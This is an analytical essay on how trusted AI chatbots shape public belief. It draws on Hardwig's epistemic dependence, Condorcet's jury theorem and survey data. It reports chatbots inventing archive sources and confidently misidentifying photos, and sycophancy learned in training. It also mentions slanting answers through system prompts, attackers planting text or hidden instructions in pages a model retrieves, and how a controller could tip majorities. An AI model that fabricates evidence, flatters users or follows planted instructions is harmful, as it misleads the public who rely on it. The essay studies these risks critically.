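# How AI Systems Trusted by the Public Shape What People Believe

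## How an AI system becomes a source people rely on for facts

Many people now ask factual questions of chatbots, which are conversational programs built on large language models (systems trained on text to produce text). Others read AI search summaries, the AI-written answers that search engines show above their ordinary results. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). When many people rely on the same few systems, a mistake in one of them, or a slant that someone has put there, can spread to the whole public, as can a correction.

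A dispute over two photographs in June 2025 shows on a small scale how people come to rely on an AI system for facts. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, posted pictures on X of National Guard soldiers sleeping on a floor, and wrote that President Trump had sent them to Los Angeles without a place to sleep. One of the first people to reply thought the pictures were too grainy to be recent, and attached an answer from OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. It falsely placed the soldiers at Kabul airport during the evacuation of August 2021 and named the US military's image service, DVIDS, as the source. *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* (Tuquero, 2025), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that the San Francisco Chronicle had first published the photos that same day, and that a search of DVIDS found neither of them. The user later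 wrote that she had also run a reverse image search and seen the photos in the Chronicle, and that they were clearly not from Afghanistan. But other people repeated the claim, which Dirks (2025), writing for the newsletter of the ratings company NewsGuard, traced to a post quoting ChatGPT that drew 214,300 views in two days.

Grok, X's own chatbot, gave the same wrong answer about the soldiers. But it answered other questions correctly during the same protests, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. It told users that a video shared by Senator Ted Cruz was probably from 2020, and that a photo of bricks supposedly left for rioters came from a Malaysian building supplier. The reply about the bricks cited fact-checks published by journalists. Nobody had published a fact-check of the troop photos when users first asked about them, which may partly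 explain the difference.

The claims people ask AI systems to check are often true. Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026) collected 47,899 posts from January and February 2026 in which people asked Grok whether another post was true. When Grok gave a plain verdict, it called the post true 51.4% of the time. So a wrong answer can lead people to reject a true claim as well as accept a false one, and a right answer can help them avoid either mistake.

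### Epistemic dependence

The user could not go to the building and look. Anyone with a belief about distant events is in the same position, and the philosopher John Hardwig gave an influential account of it in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He starts from a list of things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of the carburettor. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He suspects that he lacks the mathematical ability to ever obtain the evidence for some, such as his belief in relativity physics.

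Hardwig argues that a person can have a good reason to believe something without having evidence for it. Suppose that A has investigated a claim, p, and B has not. If B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, then B's belief in p is rational. B's reasons concern whether A did the inquiry and knew how to do it, so they add nothing to the case for p itself. B may also rely on C, who relies on A, but a chain of any length is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

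From this Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself." Someone who insisted on judging everything independently would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who practised deference, which means adopting a source's verdict in place of one's own judgement. Scientists defer too. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Work on the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Many of the 99 would not have known how a given number in the paper was obtained.

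A layperson can still ask other experts about an expert, or refuse to defer if they suspect that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to a fellow expert, who can test the argument itself. Hardwig grants that when the best experts disagree, the layperson must either suspend belief or decide on non-rational grounds.

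The formula is harder to satisfy when A is a chatbot. ChatGPT's answer about the soldiers looked like the end of a chain of sources because it gave an archive, a title and two dates. But the photograph it described did not exist, and the user could not have discovered this from the answer alone.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, apply Hardwig's argument to AI. They argue that a trustworthy source needs competence and a kind of good character: honesty, care, and candour about the limits of its knowledge. Some philosophers deny that software can hold justified beliefs or intend to communicate anything. Marchal and colleagues reply that a system whose behaviour reliably shows these qualities serves the same function as an honest witness, whatever goes on inside it. *Epistemic Trustworthiness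 in Generative AI* (2026) also avoids attributing beliefs to the software, and requires a source to be competent and responsive to the needs of the people who depend on it.

That dispute is about what the system is, but epistemic trust is a state of the user. It is the willingness to take a source's word about what is true without checking it, and users can extend it to a system whether or not the system deserves it. The practical question is whether their trust is calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with the source's actual reliability.

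### How a chatbot differs from a newspaper or an expert

A newspaper article usually carries a name, and an expert's colleagues can vouch for the expert's work, but a chatbot's answer has no author in that sense. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, suggests that people may be less likely to challenge a false statement for that reason. Hardwig's questions about motive then apply only to the company, and most users know little about what the company has told its system to do. Citations could help by showing whose authority an answer rests on. But Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers linked to a source or identified one by name. Another 59.8% referred to unidentified reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Citations also do little good if readers don't open them. *Lighthouse* (2026), a paper on building a chatbot for civil-rights archives, cites earlier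 work in which citations raised trust even when the researchers had generated them at random.

A newspaper also prints one text for all its readers, so a rival or a specialist can find an error and dispute it in public. Most chatbot conversations are private, and Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that two people who ask about the same election may get different answers. In *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, Bailey (2025) expects the move from public argument to private chats to weaken shared fact-finding, such as reporting, fact-checking and open dispute. Bailey offers no measurements to support this prediction. Grok's replies on X are a partial exception because anyone can read and contest them.

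Chatbots also cover a wider range of subjects than human experts, who usually decline to answer questions outside their field. A chatbot writes as fluently about engines as about hearts, even when its facts are less reliable on one than the other. Bailey argues that many readers take fluency as a proxy for truth. A study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, described in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), offers some experimental support for a related effect. People in the study trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was badly wrong. Convenience matters as well. A voter who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had turned to a chatbot because he had no time for the research he used to do.

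Bailey adds that an answer gains credibility from the product it appears in, such as a search engine or an email program people already use for work. Someone who reads an AI search summary may never have decided to trust an AI system. In one survey Shao cites, 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features, but only 64% realised it.

Bailey credits the page of search links with prompting people to compare sources, but the search engine chose and ranked those links, and Wack points out in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that search was never neutral. Marchal and colleagues think chatbots could also help laypeople by explaining a doctor's or lawyer's jargon, checking the advice for conflicts of interest and suggesting questions to ask. This would give patients and clients some of the means of checking an expert that Hardwig thought they mostly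 lacked.

### Where an answer comes from, and who can change it

A developer first trains a model on a large body of text, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. Those numbers store what the model learns about the world, but not which page each fact came from. This works best on subjects where the text is plentiful and consistent. Shao cites a test on scientific topics with broad consensus in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references. Where there is little text on a subject, the model still produces a plausible-sounding sentence.

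The developer then trains the model further to shape how it answers, a stage called post-training. The developer shows it examples of good answers and rewards it for answers that human raters or other models prefer. At this stage the model acquires its tone, its refusals, and its habits on disputed subjects. It can also acquire sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, because raters tend to like agreement. Adjusting one behavior can unintentionally change others, which makes it hard even for the developer to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

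The operator, the company that runs the product, then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every question and that users usually do not see. The prompt can set a persona or list sources the model should treat as unreliable. Finally, many products use retrieval, which means they fetch web pages or documents when answering a question and base the answer on them. Retrieval allows a product to answer questions about that morning's news, but it can also bring in inaccurate pages published that morning.

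| Part of the system | Who can change it directly | Who can reach it from outside | When the change shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | The developer, by choosing what to include | Anyone whose pages the developer collects, governments included | When the developer releases a new model |
| Post-training | The developer | A government, by law or pressure on the developer | When the developer releases a new version |
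| System prompt | The operator, often the developer itself | A government, by law or pressure on the operator | At the next question |
| Retrieval | The operator, by choosing the search tool and its sources | Any publisher whose pages the search returns | Once the search tool finds the page |

A company that both develops and runs a chatbot can influence all of these. An outside publisher can influence only the training text and the retrieved pages, but needs nobody's permission to try. The system prompt is the quickest to change, because changing it requires no training and affects every user at once. Experts quoted in Dawn's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) warned that programmers can bias answers deliberately. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) lists "unrequested claims about the persecution of white people" among Grok's errors. Those claims followed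 a change to Grok's system prompt in May 2025.

### From one answer to what a public believes

An AI system can shift what the public believes only if people use it for questions of fact and trust it. Many of them must also change their beliefs at the same time because of its answers, whether those answers are true or false.

Each link can fail separately. People may use a chatbot but discount what it tells them, or trust it on matters where they already agreed with it. Each link also needs different evidence. Surveys can measure use and stated trust, although the trust people report may not match what they do with an answer. Tests of deployed systems measure how often the answers are right. Showing that an answer changed people's beliefs requires an experiment with a comparison group that did not see it. Experiments with separate participants cannot show what happens when a whole public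 gets the same answer in the same week and its members then talk to each other. Researchers need records of public use to study that.

The last link depends on many people consulting the same source, so that its errors become theirs at the same time. On July 26, 2025, an Associated Press photographer took a picture of a girl in Gaza City. When many X users asked Grok about the picture, it replied that the photo showed a Yazidi girl in Iraq in 2014, and users then spread that answer across X to dismiss the picture as a lie, as DW (2025) reported. If those users had each asked a different acquaintance instead, they would have been very unlikely to all get the same wrong country and year.

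There are limits to this. Wack and Warren summarise a study by Bobek and colleagues, which found that Grok's replies often reach only small audiences. People also consult more than one system. In September 2026, Grok repeatedly called an altered photo from a White House dinner authentic, while ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rejected it and Microsoft's Copilot found the evidence insufficient, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). Someone who asked all four would not have relied on Grok alone, but would have faced the disagreement among experts that Hardwig describes.

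### Error, slant and contamination

A false answer may result from an unintended error, from a slant that the system's controller deliberately added, or from outsiders contaminating the material the system draws on. The user sees the same confident answer in each case.

In March 2026, Grok gave what look like mistaken answers about a café video that Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, had posted amid rumours of his death. Asked whether the video was real, Grok called it a deepfake and then wrote in a follow-up that it was "100% sure" (NewsX, 2026). Reuters verified the video's place and date, according to the AI Incident Database (2026). PolitiFact (2026) describes a forensic company's analysis that found no sign of AI, although a university team's results were mixed. Mistaken answers of this kind can still include claims taken from a rumour. In the same affair, BOOM, an Indian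 fact-checking site, found Grok citing a supposed sixth finger as proof of fakery after human fact-checkers had already explained it as an optical illusion.

Slant is harder to define, because every developer must shape its model's answers. The word fits best when whoever controls the system makes its answers favour a view more than the evidence supports. Slant corresponds to the bias and bad faith that Hardwig accepted as grounds for refusing to defer, but a user who cannot see the system prompt or the post-training is unlikely to detect it from a single answer.

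Contamination is easiest in a data void, a topic with so few reliable pages that a search returns whatever someone has planted there. Marchal and colleagues describe attackers who inject misleading text into the documents a system retrieves, or who hide instructions to the model inside a web page. Contamination can also happen without an attacker. In February 2025, Google's AI search summary presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers, though the story's writer was presumably not targeting Google. This could equally be called a reading error by the system. *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, raised the same question of whether the sources or the system's reading of them was at fault. It found that AI summaries repeated false captions from social media. Google blamed the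 visual search results, which had matched the images with false posts, rather than the summaries based on them.

Better retrieval might have prevented those captions, but it would not fix a slanted system prompt. Outsiders can try to correct the public record, but this may not work. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, and got misinformation both before and after it published its own articles about them.

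## Theory: what happens to a public that relies on one source

A large group can be much more reliable than any of its members. The best-known explanation is a theorem that the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. Political theorists use it to argue that majorities can be good at finding the truth. The same mathematics shows what changes when some members of the group defer to one source.

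### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a group must choose between two answers to a question, one of them correct. Each member has the same probability p, above one half, of being right, and the group adopts the majority's answer. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member. Its advantage grows with the size of the group, and a very large group is almost certain to be right.

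In *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, the philosopher David Estlund (1994) considers three people who are each right two times out of three. All three are right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × (2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3) = 12/27, since any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right with probability 20/27, or about 74%, compared with 67% for each person alone. In a large group, the majority can be reliable even if each person is only slightly better than chance. Estlund calculates that 250 people who are each right 51% of the time form a correct majority 62% of the time, and 10,000 such people do so 98% of the time.

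Multiplying the probabilities like this is valid only if people are right or wrong independently of each other, meaning that learning one person got the question right doesn't change the probability that another did. Independent people may still agree often. Two people who are each right 90% of the time will usually give the same answer, because both are usually right. People are not independent if they tend to be wrong together more often than chance would produce. In a big group, these shared errors don't cancel out the way independent errors largely do.

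### One source and a thousand people

If 1,001 people are each independently right with probability 0.55, about 551 of them will be right on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. A majority is 501 people, which is more than three standard deviations below that average, so the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

If 20% of the people instead defer to a single source that is right 90% of the time, while the rest judge for themselves as before, average individual accuracy rises to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.62. But the majority's answer now depends on the source. When the source is right, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 64% of people are right, so the majority is almost certainly right. When the source is wrong, only 0.8 × 0.55 = 44% of people are right, so the majority is almost certainly wrong. The majority is therefore wrong about one time in ten, up from less than one in a thousand when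 everyone judged for themselves.

The share of people who defer can be much smaller than 20% and still have this effect. Call it d. When the source is wrong, the only people who can be right are those who judge for themselves, so the share of correct answers is (1 − d)p. A large majority will be wrong if this is less than one half, which happens when

d > 1 − 1/(2p).

When p = 0.55, the threshold is 9.1%, or one person in eleven. Above it, a large majority gives the source's answer, whether it is right or wrong.

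Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, gives a more general version that also covers questions with more than two answers and people of unequal ability. Its threshold is Δp/(1 + Δp), where Δp is the margin by which people who judge alone favour the correct answer over any other. In the example, Δp is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, so the threshold is again 0.10/1.10, or 9.1%. Neither formula includes the source's accuracy, which determines how often the majority will be wrong but not how many people must defer before the source decides the outcome. Karge credits Kai Spiekermann and Robert Goodin with a threshold of this kind from 2012.

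| Chance that a person judging alone is right | Share of deferrers above which a large majority follows the source |
|---|---|
| 51% | 2.0% |
| 55% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 16.7% |
| 70% | 28.6% |
| 90% | 44.4% |

The threshold is sharp only in a very large group. Among 1,001 people with p = 0.55, the majority is still right when the source is wrong about 92% of the time if 5% of people defer to the source, and about 2% of the time if 15% do.

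### When the public is already wrong

Condorcet's theorem also works in reverse. If each person has only a 0.45 probability of being right, as might happen where a misconception is common, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows. A majority of 1,001 such people would be right less than one time in a thousand.

Suppose a share d of them defer to a source that has the correct answer. The share of correct answers is then d + (1 − d) × 0.45, which passes one half when d is greater than 0.05/0.55, or 9.1%. The threshold is the same as before because the two cases are symmetric. If 20% defer to a source that is right 90% of the time, the majority goes from almost always wrong to right about 90% of the time.

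Whether a public gains from a common source depends on how often its majority would have been right without one. Relying on a source that is right on 90 questions out of 100 makes things worse if the unaided majority would be right on 99, but much better if the majority would be right on only 70. It is hard to say where real publics fall in this range. Many popular misconceptions are shared errors that people may have picked up from older common sources.

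### What a manipulator could do

Someone who controls the source can change the majority's answer without persuading most people. In the example, only one person in eleven has to defer to the source.

A wrong source can most easily tip the majority on questions where people are closely divided. If people judging alone are right 51% of the time, the majority becomes wrong once about 2% of them follow the source instead. If 90% already know the answer, it takes about 44%, which may be out of reach. A manipulator would therefore do better with an obscure or newly disputed claim than with a well-known fact.

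People also have more reason to defer to a source that is usually right, and such a source can stay right on almost everything while giving a false answer on the one question its controller cares about. *Are good leaders truly good?* (*Analysis*, 2023) makes a related argument that Condorcet's result can fail precisely when an opinion leader is reliable, so leaders who are good in themselves may be bad for a democracy that relies on the majority to find the truth.

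If most people already believe something false, a manipulator may only need to stop the source from correcting it, for instance by having a chatbot decline to answer. But an honest source can correct a mistaken majority with the same small share of people deferring to it that a manipulator would need to mislead the public. A manipulator also risks being discovered, after which fewer people may defer to the source.

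### How many independent opinions remain

Another way to measure the loss is to calculate how many people answering independently would be as informative as the group. Let γ be the correlation between any two people's answers, which is 0 if they are right or wrong independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together.

The share of people who are right varies from question to question. If n people are independent, the variance of that share is v/n, where v is the variance of one person's answer. If they are correlated, the variance is larger, (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)γ), because each person's errors overlap with those of the n − 1 others. A correlated group therefore varies as much as a smaller independent group of size

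n/(1 + (n − 1)γ).

As n grows, this number levels off at 1/γ, because averaging over more people cancels their private errors but not the error they share. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives the example of a thousand people with a correlation of 0.1, who are worth about ten independent people. Ten million such people would also be worth about ten.

In the earlier example, where 20% defer to a source that is right 90% of the time, Karge's formulas give a correlation of 0.015. The 1,001 people are then equivalent to about 61 independent people, and adding more could not raise that above about 65. If the source is as accurate as the people, the correlation equals the square of the share who defer, so at the 9.1% threshold it is about 0.008. Comparing people's answers two at a time would show almost no connection between them, even though the source was about to decide the majority.

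The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, not how likely the majority is to be correct. Sixty-one independent people who are each right 62% of the time would form a correct majority about 97% of the time, whereas the group in the example does so 90% of the time. Aksu proves that in a very large group, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that shared circumstances push average accuracy below one half. In the example, this happens when the source is wrong, which is 10% of the time. If fewer than 9.1% of people defer to the source, a wrong answer cannot pull average accuracy that low, and the majority in a large group is almost certain to be right despite the correlation.

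### What the model leaves out

The calculation depends on the source giving everyone the same wrong answer. Chatbots often give different answers to people who ask about the same thing, such as an election. If the source in the example made its mistakes separately for each person, they would cancel out, and the majority of 1,001 people with an accuracy of 0.62 would almost always be right. The harm comes from repeated mistakes, as when Grok told one user after another that the photograph of the girl in Gaza City was taken in Iraq.

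People can also defer to different sources. If 20% follow a source that is wrong, the majority recovers once more than about 13% follow another that is right. Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, study a public in which a few sources never change their answers and everyone else repeatedly copies either a source or another person. If three sources are right and two are wrong, each person ends up right 60% of the time, and their formula implies that the majority of a very large public is right about 69% of the time. Having more sources helps even when their average quality stays the same. With thirty sources right and twenty wrong, each person is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is right about 92% of the time.

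This works only if the sources err independently, and Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found strongly correlated errors among three companies' models. Suppose that three chatbots err independently and are each right 90% of the time. Their majority is right 97% of the time, and they all agree 73% of the time. When they all agree, they are almost always right. If they share their errors, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right, but this is hard for someone comparing their answers to see.

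Disagreement among advisers can also mislead. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that with twenty independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. Yet in about 61% of cases the user would see at least two advisers on each side. The user might take this for a real controversy or give up on the question, even though such splits are normal among advisers this accurate.

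In the simple model, people also never talk to each other. They did in experiments by the sociologist Damon Centola, described in Government Executive's *Groups Are Often Smarter Without 'Opinion Leaders'* (2017). Discussion improved everyone's judgment when all had equal influence, but an influential leader could lead the whole group astray. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, are less optimistic about discussion. In their simulations, social contact made the majority less accurate than if people had responded only to the committed sources. But their simulated voters copy each other without weighing what they copy, which real people don't have to do.

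The two lines of work agree about concentrated influence. In Braha and de Aguiar's simulations, majorities were less accurate in networks with a few highly connected people than in networks where people mostly dealt with their neighbours. A popular chatbot is connected to far more people than any person is. If its users pass on its answers, it also influences people who never consulted it.

A public can tolerate a good deal of deference if a minority of users properly check what they are told. Aksu's result for checking uses odds. A source that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. Suppose a check passes 80% of true answers and 20% of false ones. An answer that passes then has odds of 36 to 1, or about a 97% chance of being right. But the improvement requires new evidence. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure adds little, and so does a web search that returns the false page the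 chatbot relied on. In the example with 20% deferring, the majority is still right when the source is wrong if more than three in ten of the deferrers check the answer and find the truth.

Estlund goes further and argues that deference need not destroy independence. He constructs a case with a leader who is right 80% of the time and two voters who each agree with the leader 60% of the time. Their accuracy is 0.6, up from 0.55 when their agreement with the leader was a matter of chance, and whether one voter is right is still independent of whether the other is. But the case has to be carefully balanced so that the voters' tendency to err on different occasions when the leader is right offsets their tendency to be right or wrong together when the leader is wrong. In Karge's model, each person simply copies the source some of the time, which always produces a positive correlation unless the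 source's answer is certain in advance. That seems a better description of people reading the same chatbot's reply, although Estlund is right that a common influence alone does not determine whether people's judgments are independent.

### Reasons, judgment and control

Condorcet's theorem is about whether the public reaches the right answer. Many democratic theorists also care how it does so, and some of their objections to relying on AI would apply even to a very accurate system.

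One objection to relying on a single source comes from deliberative democracy, the theory that citizens owe each other reasons for the decisions they impose on one another. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, draw on this tradition, in which a legitimate decision requires "mutual justification among free and equal citizens" as well as a count of preferences. If someone's only reason for believing that a policy raised unemployment is that a chatbot said so, they will struggle to justify that belief to a neighbour who doesn't trust the chatbot.

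People also rely on doctors and statisticians whose reasoning they cannot reproduce, and Hardwig argued that this is often rational. So deliberation cannot require every citizen to have the evidence. A more plausible requirement is that somebody has it, and that people who doubt the claim can find the evidence and dispute it. A chatbot that links to the employment figures and describes the main disagreement about them may leave the two neighbours better able to argue.

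Deliberation is also vulnerable to what Enríquez and colleagues call correlation neglect, the tendency to treat sources as independent when they share the same information. When five friends agree about a claim, their agreement looks like five pieces of evidence, but it is closer to one if they all asked the same chatbot, and they may not think to mention that they did.

A second objection concerns epistemic agency, a person's capacity to form and revise beliefs for reasons they recognise as their own. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) argue that people can hand over part of this capacity to an AI system, and set three conditions for what they call belief offloading. The person must adopt a belief at least partly because of how the system presented it, reason from the belief or act on it, and keep being guided by it in other situations. In one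 of their examples, a citizen asks an AI system whether a policy is justified, accepts its premises, repeats its framing to friends, and eventually absorbs the values behind it.

Guingrich and colleagues contrast offloading with delegation, in which a person asks the system to collect the arguments but decides for themselves. The line between the two is not always clear, because the system's choice of arguments influences the decision. They accept that offloading comes in degrees and that people may do it without noticing. Their paper is conceptual, and they leave it to future research to establish how often offloading happens and who is most prone to it.

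If reliance does weaken people's judgment, the effect on the majority could be larger than it first appears. Suppose the accuracy of people judging alone falls from 55% to 52%. The level of deference at which the source decides the majority then falls from 9.1% to 3.8%. People who have less confidence in their own judgment may also defer more often, so deference could rise as the threshold falls.

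The third objection is about who controls the source. Guingrich and colleagues point out that most users of large language models rely on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so an update to one of them could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction. A company might never abuse this position, but the public would still depend on its good behaviour. Even accurate beliefs would be less secure than they look if one company could change the answers without asking anyone.

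### AI systems as epistemic agents

Marchal and colleagues expect these problems to grow as AI systems begin to act with less supervision. They define an epistemic AI agent as a system that can pursue goals such as finding or evaluating information without sustained human input, and that actively shapes its information environment. A system that researches a subject by itself, publishes a report and updates an online reference work clearly fits this definition, while a chatbot that answers one question from memory barely does.

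Such a system can influence even people who never use it. Marchal and colleagues warn that poorly aligned agents could cause cognitive deskilling and "epistemic drift", and an example in their paper suggests how this drift might begin. An AI system preparing a report on market sentiment finds a fictional story on social media about a company's collapse and reports it as news. Other systems repeat the report, so anyone who checks finds several sources that seem to confirm the story. In terms of the jury theorem, the error has spread from the people who deferred to the system to the evidence that everyone else uses to judge for themselves.

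They set three conditions for trusting an epistemic agent. The first is demonstrable competence, which includes distinguishing established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and keeping up as facts change. An agent that learns there is a new pope, for example, should also update what it says about the Catholic Church's positions. The second is falsifiability. An agent should provide a record of the evidence and tools it used, in a form that lets others prove it wrong, and should state what would disprove its conclusion. The third is epistemically virtuous behaviour, which includes the honesty and candour already mentioned as well as a readiness to revise conclusions.

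Competence alone would not answer the democratic objections. In the worked example, a more accurate source makes the majority wrong less often, but the majority still follows it. Falsifiability answers them better, because it gives critics something to dispute and helps the minority who check. It is also the hardest of the three to achieve. Marchal and colleagues concede that the reasoning a model displays may be an after-the-fact rationalisation. They add that users may ignore a complicated explanation, or trust the system more just because it gives one.

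A system could meet all three conditions and still belong to one company. Marchal and colleagues address this separately, proposing that AI knowledge systems should be open to revision, accountable to the public and decentralised "rather than owned by a single entity".

### The broadcaster objection

People relied on common sources long before chatbots. Estlund wrote about political parties and the national press in 1994, and earlier generations got much of their news from a handful of broadcasters and looked up facts in the same few encyclopedias. If 20% of a country believed whatever the evening news reported, that country was already past the threshold in the example. Democracies survived this, so one might conclude that the theory overstates the danger.

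The objection is right about the mathematics, since the theorem applies equally to chatbots and television channels. People in a country with one state broadcaster depended more on a single controller than people who can choose among several chatbots do today. The argument that AI is dangerous merely because a few companies provide it is therefore weak unless one also accepts it for broadcasters. Many people did accept it, and many democracies responded by limiting media ownership and setting rules on impartiality.

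Broadcasters and newspapers made their mistakes in public, where anyone who knew better could object. Wikipedia keeps a public record of its edits. Spiro describes AI, by contrast, as "a single, authoritative, always-available source that many individuals consult privately". If a chatbot gives a million people the same wrong answer in private conversations, someone who knows better may never see it. An operator can also change the system prompt overnight, and there may be no record of the old answers to compare with the new ones.

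Guingrich and colleagues reply instead that ordinary testimony passes on a belief that someone holds, whereas an AI system generates and frames a claim in a way the user would not have done alone. This contrast is less convincing for encyclopedias, whose editors also select and combine material in ways their readers could not. Chatbots differ more clearly in scope. An encyclopedia has a fixed set of articles and a broadcaster has limited airtime, but a chatbot will answer almost any question, including the small factual ones that people used to settle by asking around. The public was most likely to have many separate sources for those questions.

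Chatbots have an advantage over broadcasters in that users can ask them for evidence and put the opposing case to them. How much this helps depends on whether users do so, and on whether the system responds to good objections or gives way to any objection.

### Wider access and better deliberation

Marchal and colleagues think that AI agents could give many more people something like a lawyer, doctor or statistician to consult whenever they have a question, with explanations suited to what each person already knows. They also suggest that an agent could point out fallacies in political speeches as people listen, or argue the other side when a group has agreed too quickly. An agent could help to transcribe oral traditions that archives have neglected, which would add to the stock of knowledge instead of narrowing it.

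The jury theorem gives some support to this hope. If better explanations raised the accuracy of people judging for themselves from 55% to 60%, the threshold would rise from 9.1% to 16.7%, and the public would be harder to mislead. The gain would depend on people learning to judge the question, because those who only memorise the system's verdict are still deferring to it. The same chatbot can teach people to judge or just give them a verdict, depending on what they ask for and how it replies.

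Good deliberation is expensive. Citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study an issue and make recommendations, typically have 50 to 200 members, and even well-funded deliberative polls reach only a few hundred. Public consultations reach more people, but most participants state their view without responding to anyone else's. Enríquez and colleagues argue that language models could summarise thousands of contributions, translate between participants, help people express their views and keep the discussion civil, at a small cost for each additional person. They want AI to assist citizens without deciding for them, and would keep it separate from formal decisions.

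Their proposal answers the first two democratic objections better than the third. People who read and respond to each other's arguments are giving reasons and using their own judgment, even if software helps them. But participants who cannot read ten thousand comments will depend on the summary, which then becomes a common source itself. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that models tend to underrepresent minority views when they summarise. If one model writes the summary for everybody, a view it leaves out may drop out of the discussion without anyone arguing against it. Publishing the original comments and letting rival groups produce summaries with different systems would at least give participants a way to notice the omission.

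## Surveys of who uses AI for facts and who trusts it

In the worked example of the jury theorem, a source determined the majority's answer once one person in eleven deferred to it. Pollsters have asked people how often they use AI and whether they trust it, but not how often they defer to it. The results depend heavily on the wording of the questions.

### How many people ask AI for facts

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at Oxford, surveys news audiences in dozens of countries every year for its Digital News Report. A chapter of the latest edition, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that 10% of people use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source of news.

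Between August 24 and 30, 2026, the Pew Research Center similarly asked 5,166 American adults how often they get news from "AI chatbots like ChatGPT or Gemini". *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 3% answered "often", 12% "sometimes", 20% "rarely" and 65% "never". Pew's headline figure of 15% combines the first two answers and is up from 9% in 2025. Counting those who answered "rarely", 35% get some news this way.

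Both questions were about news, and people ask many factual questions that they would not call news. *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026), another Reuters Institute study, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine countries between August 14 and September 28, 2026. In the past week, 38% had used generative AI to get information, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. Only 9% had used it for news in the six countries tracked since 2024. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) breaks down the information category for those six countries. It reports that 24% had used AI to research a topic, 20% had asked it for advice, and 18% had asked it factual questions. The 18% comes closest to measuring how many people use AI to find out what is true, though someone who asks Grok whether a post is real might count that under any of these categories or none.

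The two organisations also recruit respondents differently. Pew uses a standing panel of randomly selected adults, as Reed explains in *Methodology* (2026). YouGov, the polling company that ran the nine-country survey online, filled quotas for age, gender, region, education and political leaning. People who take online surveys may be keener on online tools than others of the same age and education, so YouGov's figures could be somewhat high. For this reason, Simon and colleagues treat differences of two percentage points or less as meaningless. A rise from 24% to 38% in one year is much too large to dismiss that way.

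Two polls taken before the US midterm elections of November 2026 show how much wording matters. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a poll by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. It found that 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Two weeks later, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported Pew's figure of 8%. AP-NORC's question covered planned as well as past use, and it mentioned AI in general rather than chatbots specifically. A voter who had read an AI search summary about a candidate could truthfully say yes to AP-NORC and no to Pew.

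On a question where people judging alone do little better than chance, the threshold is about 2%, so even 8% would be enough to matter. But the 8% would all have to ask the same question and get the same wrong answer, and they use different products. In the nine-country survey, people who used generative AI every week used about two systems on average.

### Who the users are

Younger people and heavy news consumers are more likely to use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute found that 17% of the youngest age group do so, compared with 5% of the oldest. The share is 18% among the heaviest news consumers and 7% among people who get news once a day. Use is also higher at the political extremes, at 16% on the far left and 15% on the far right, which the Reuters Institute attributes partly to those groups' greater interest in news.

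So far, the people who get news from chatbots tend to be those with the most other sources to compare it with, which should make a chatbot's mistakes easier for them to catch. But people who follow the news closely may also be the ones their friends ask about it, so an error they miss could reach more people.

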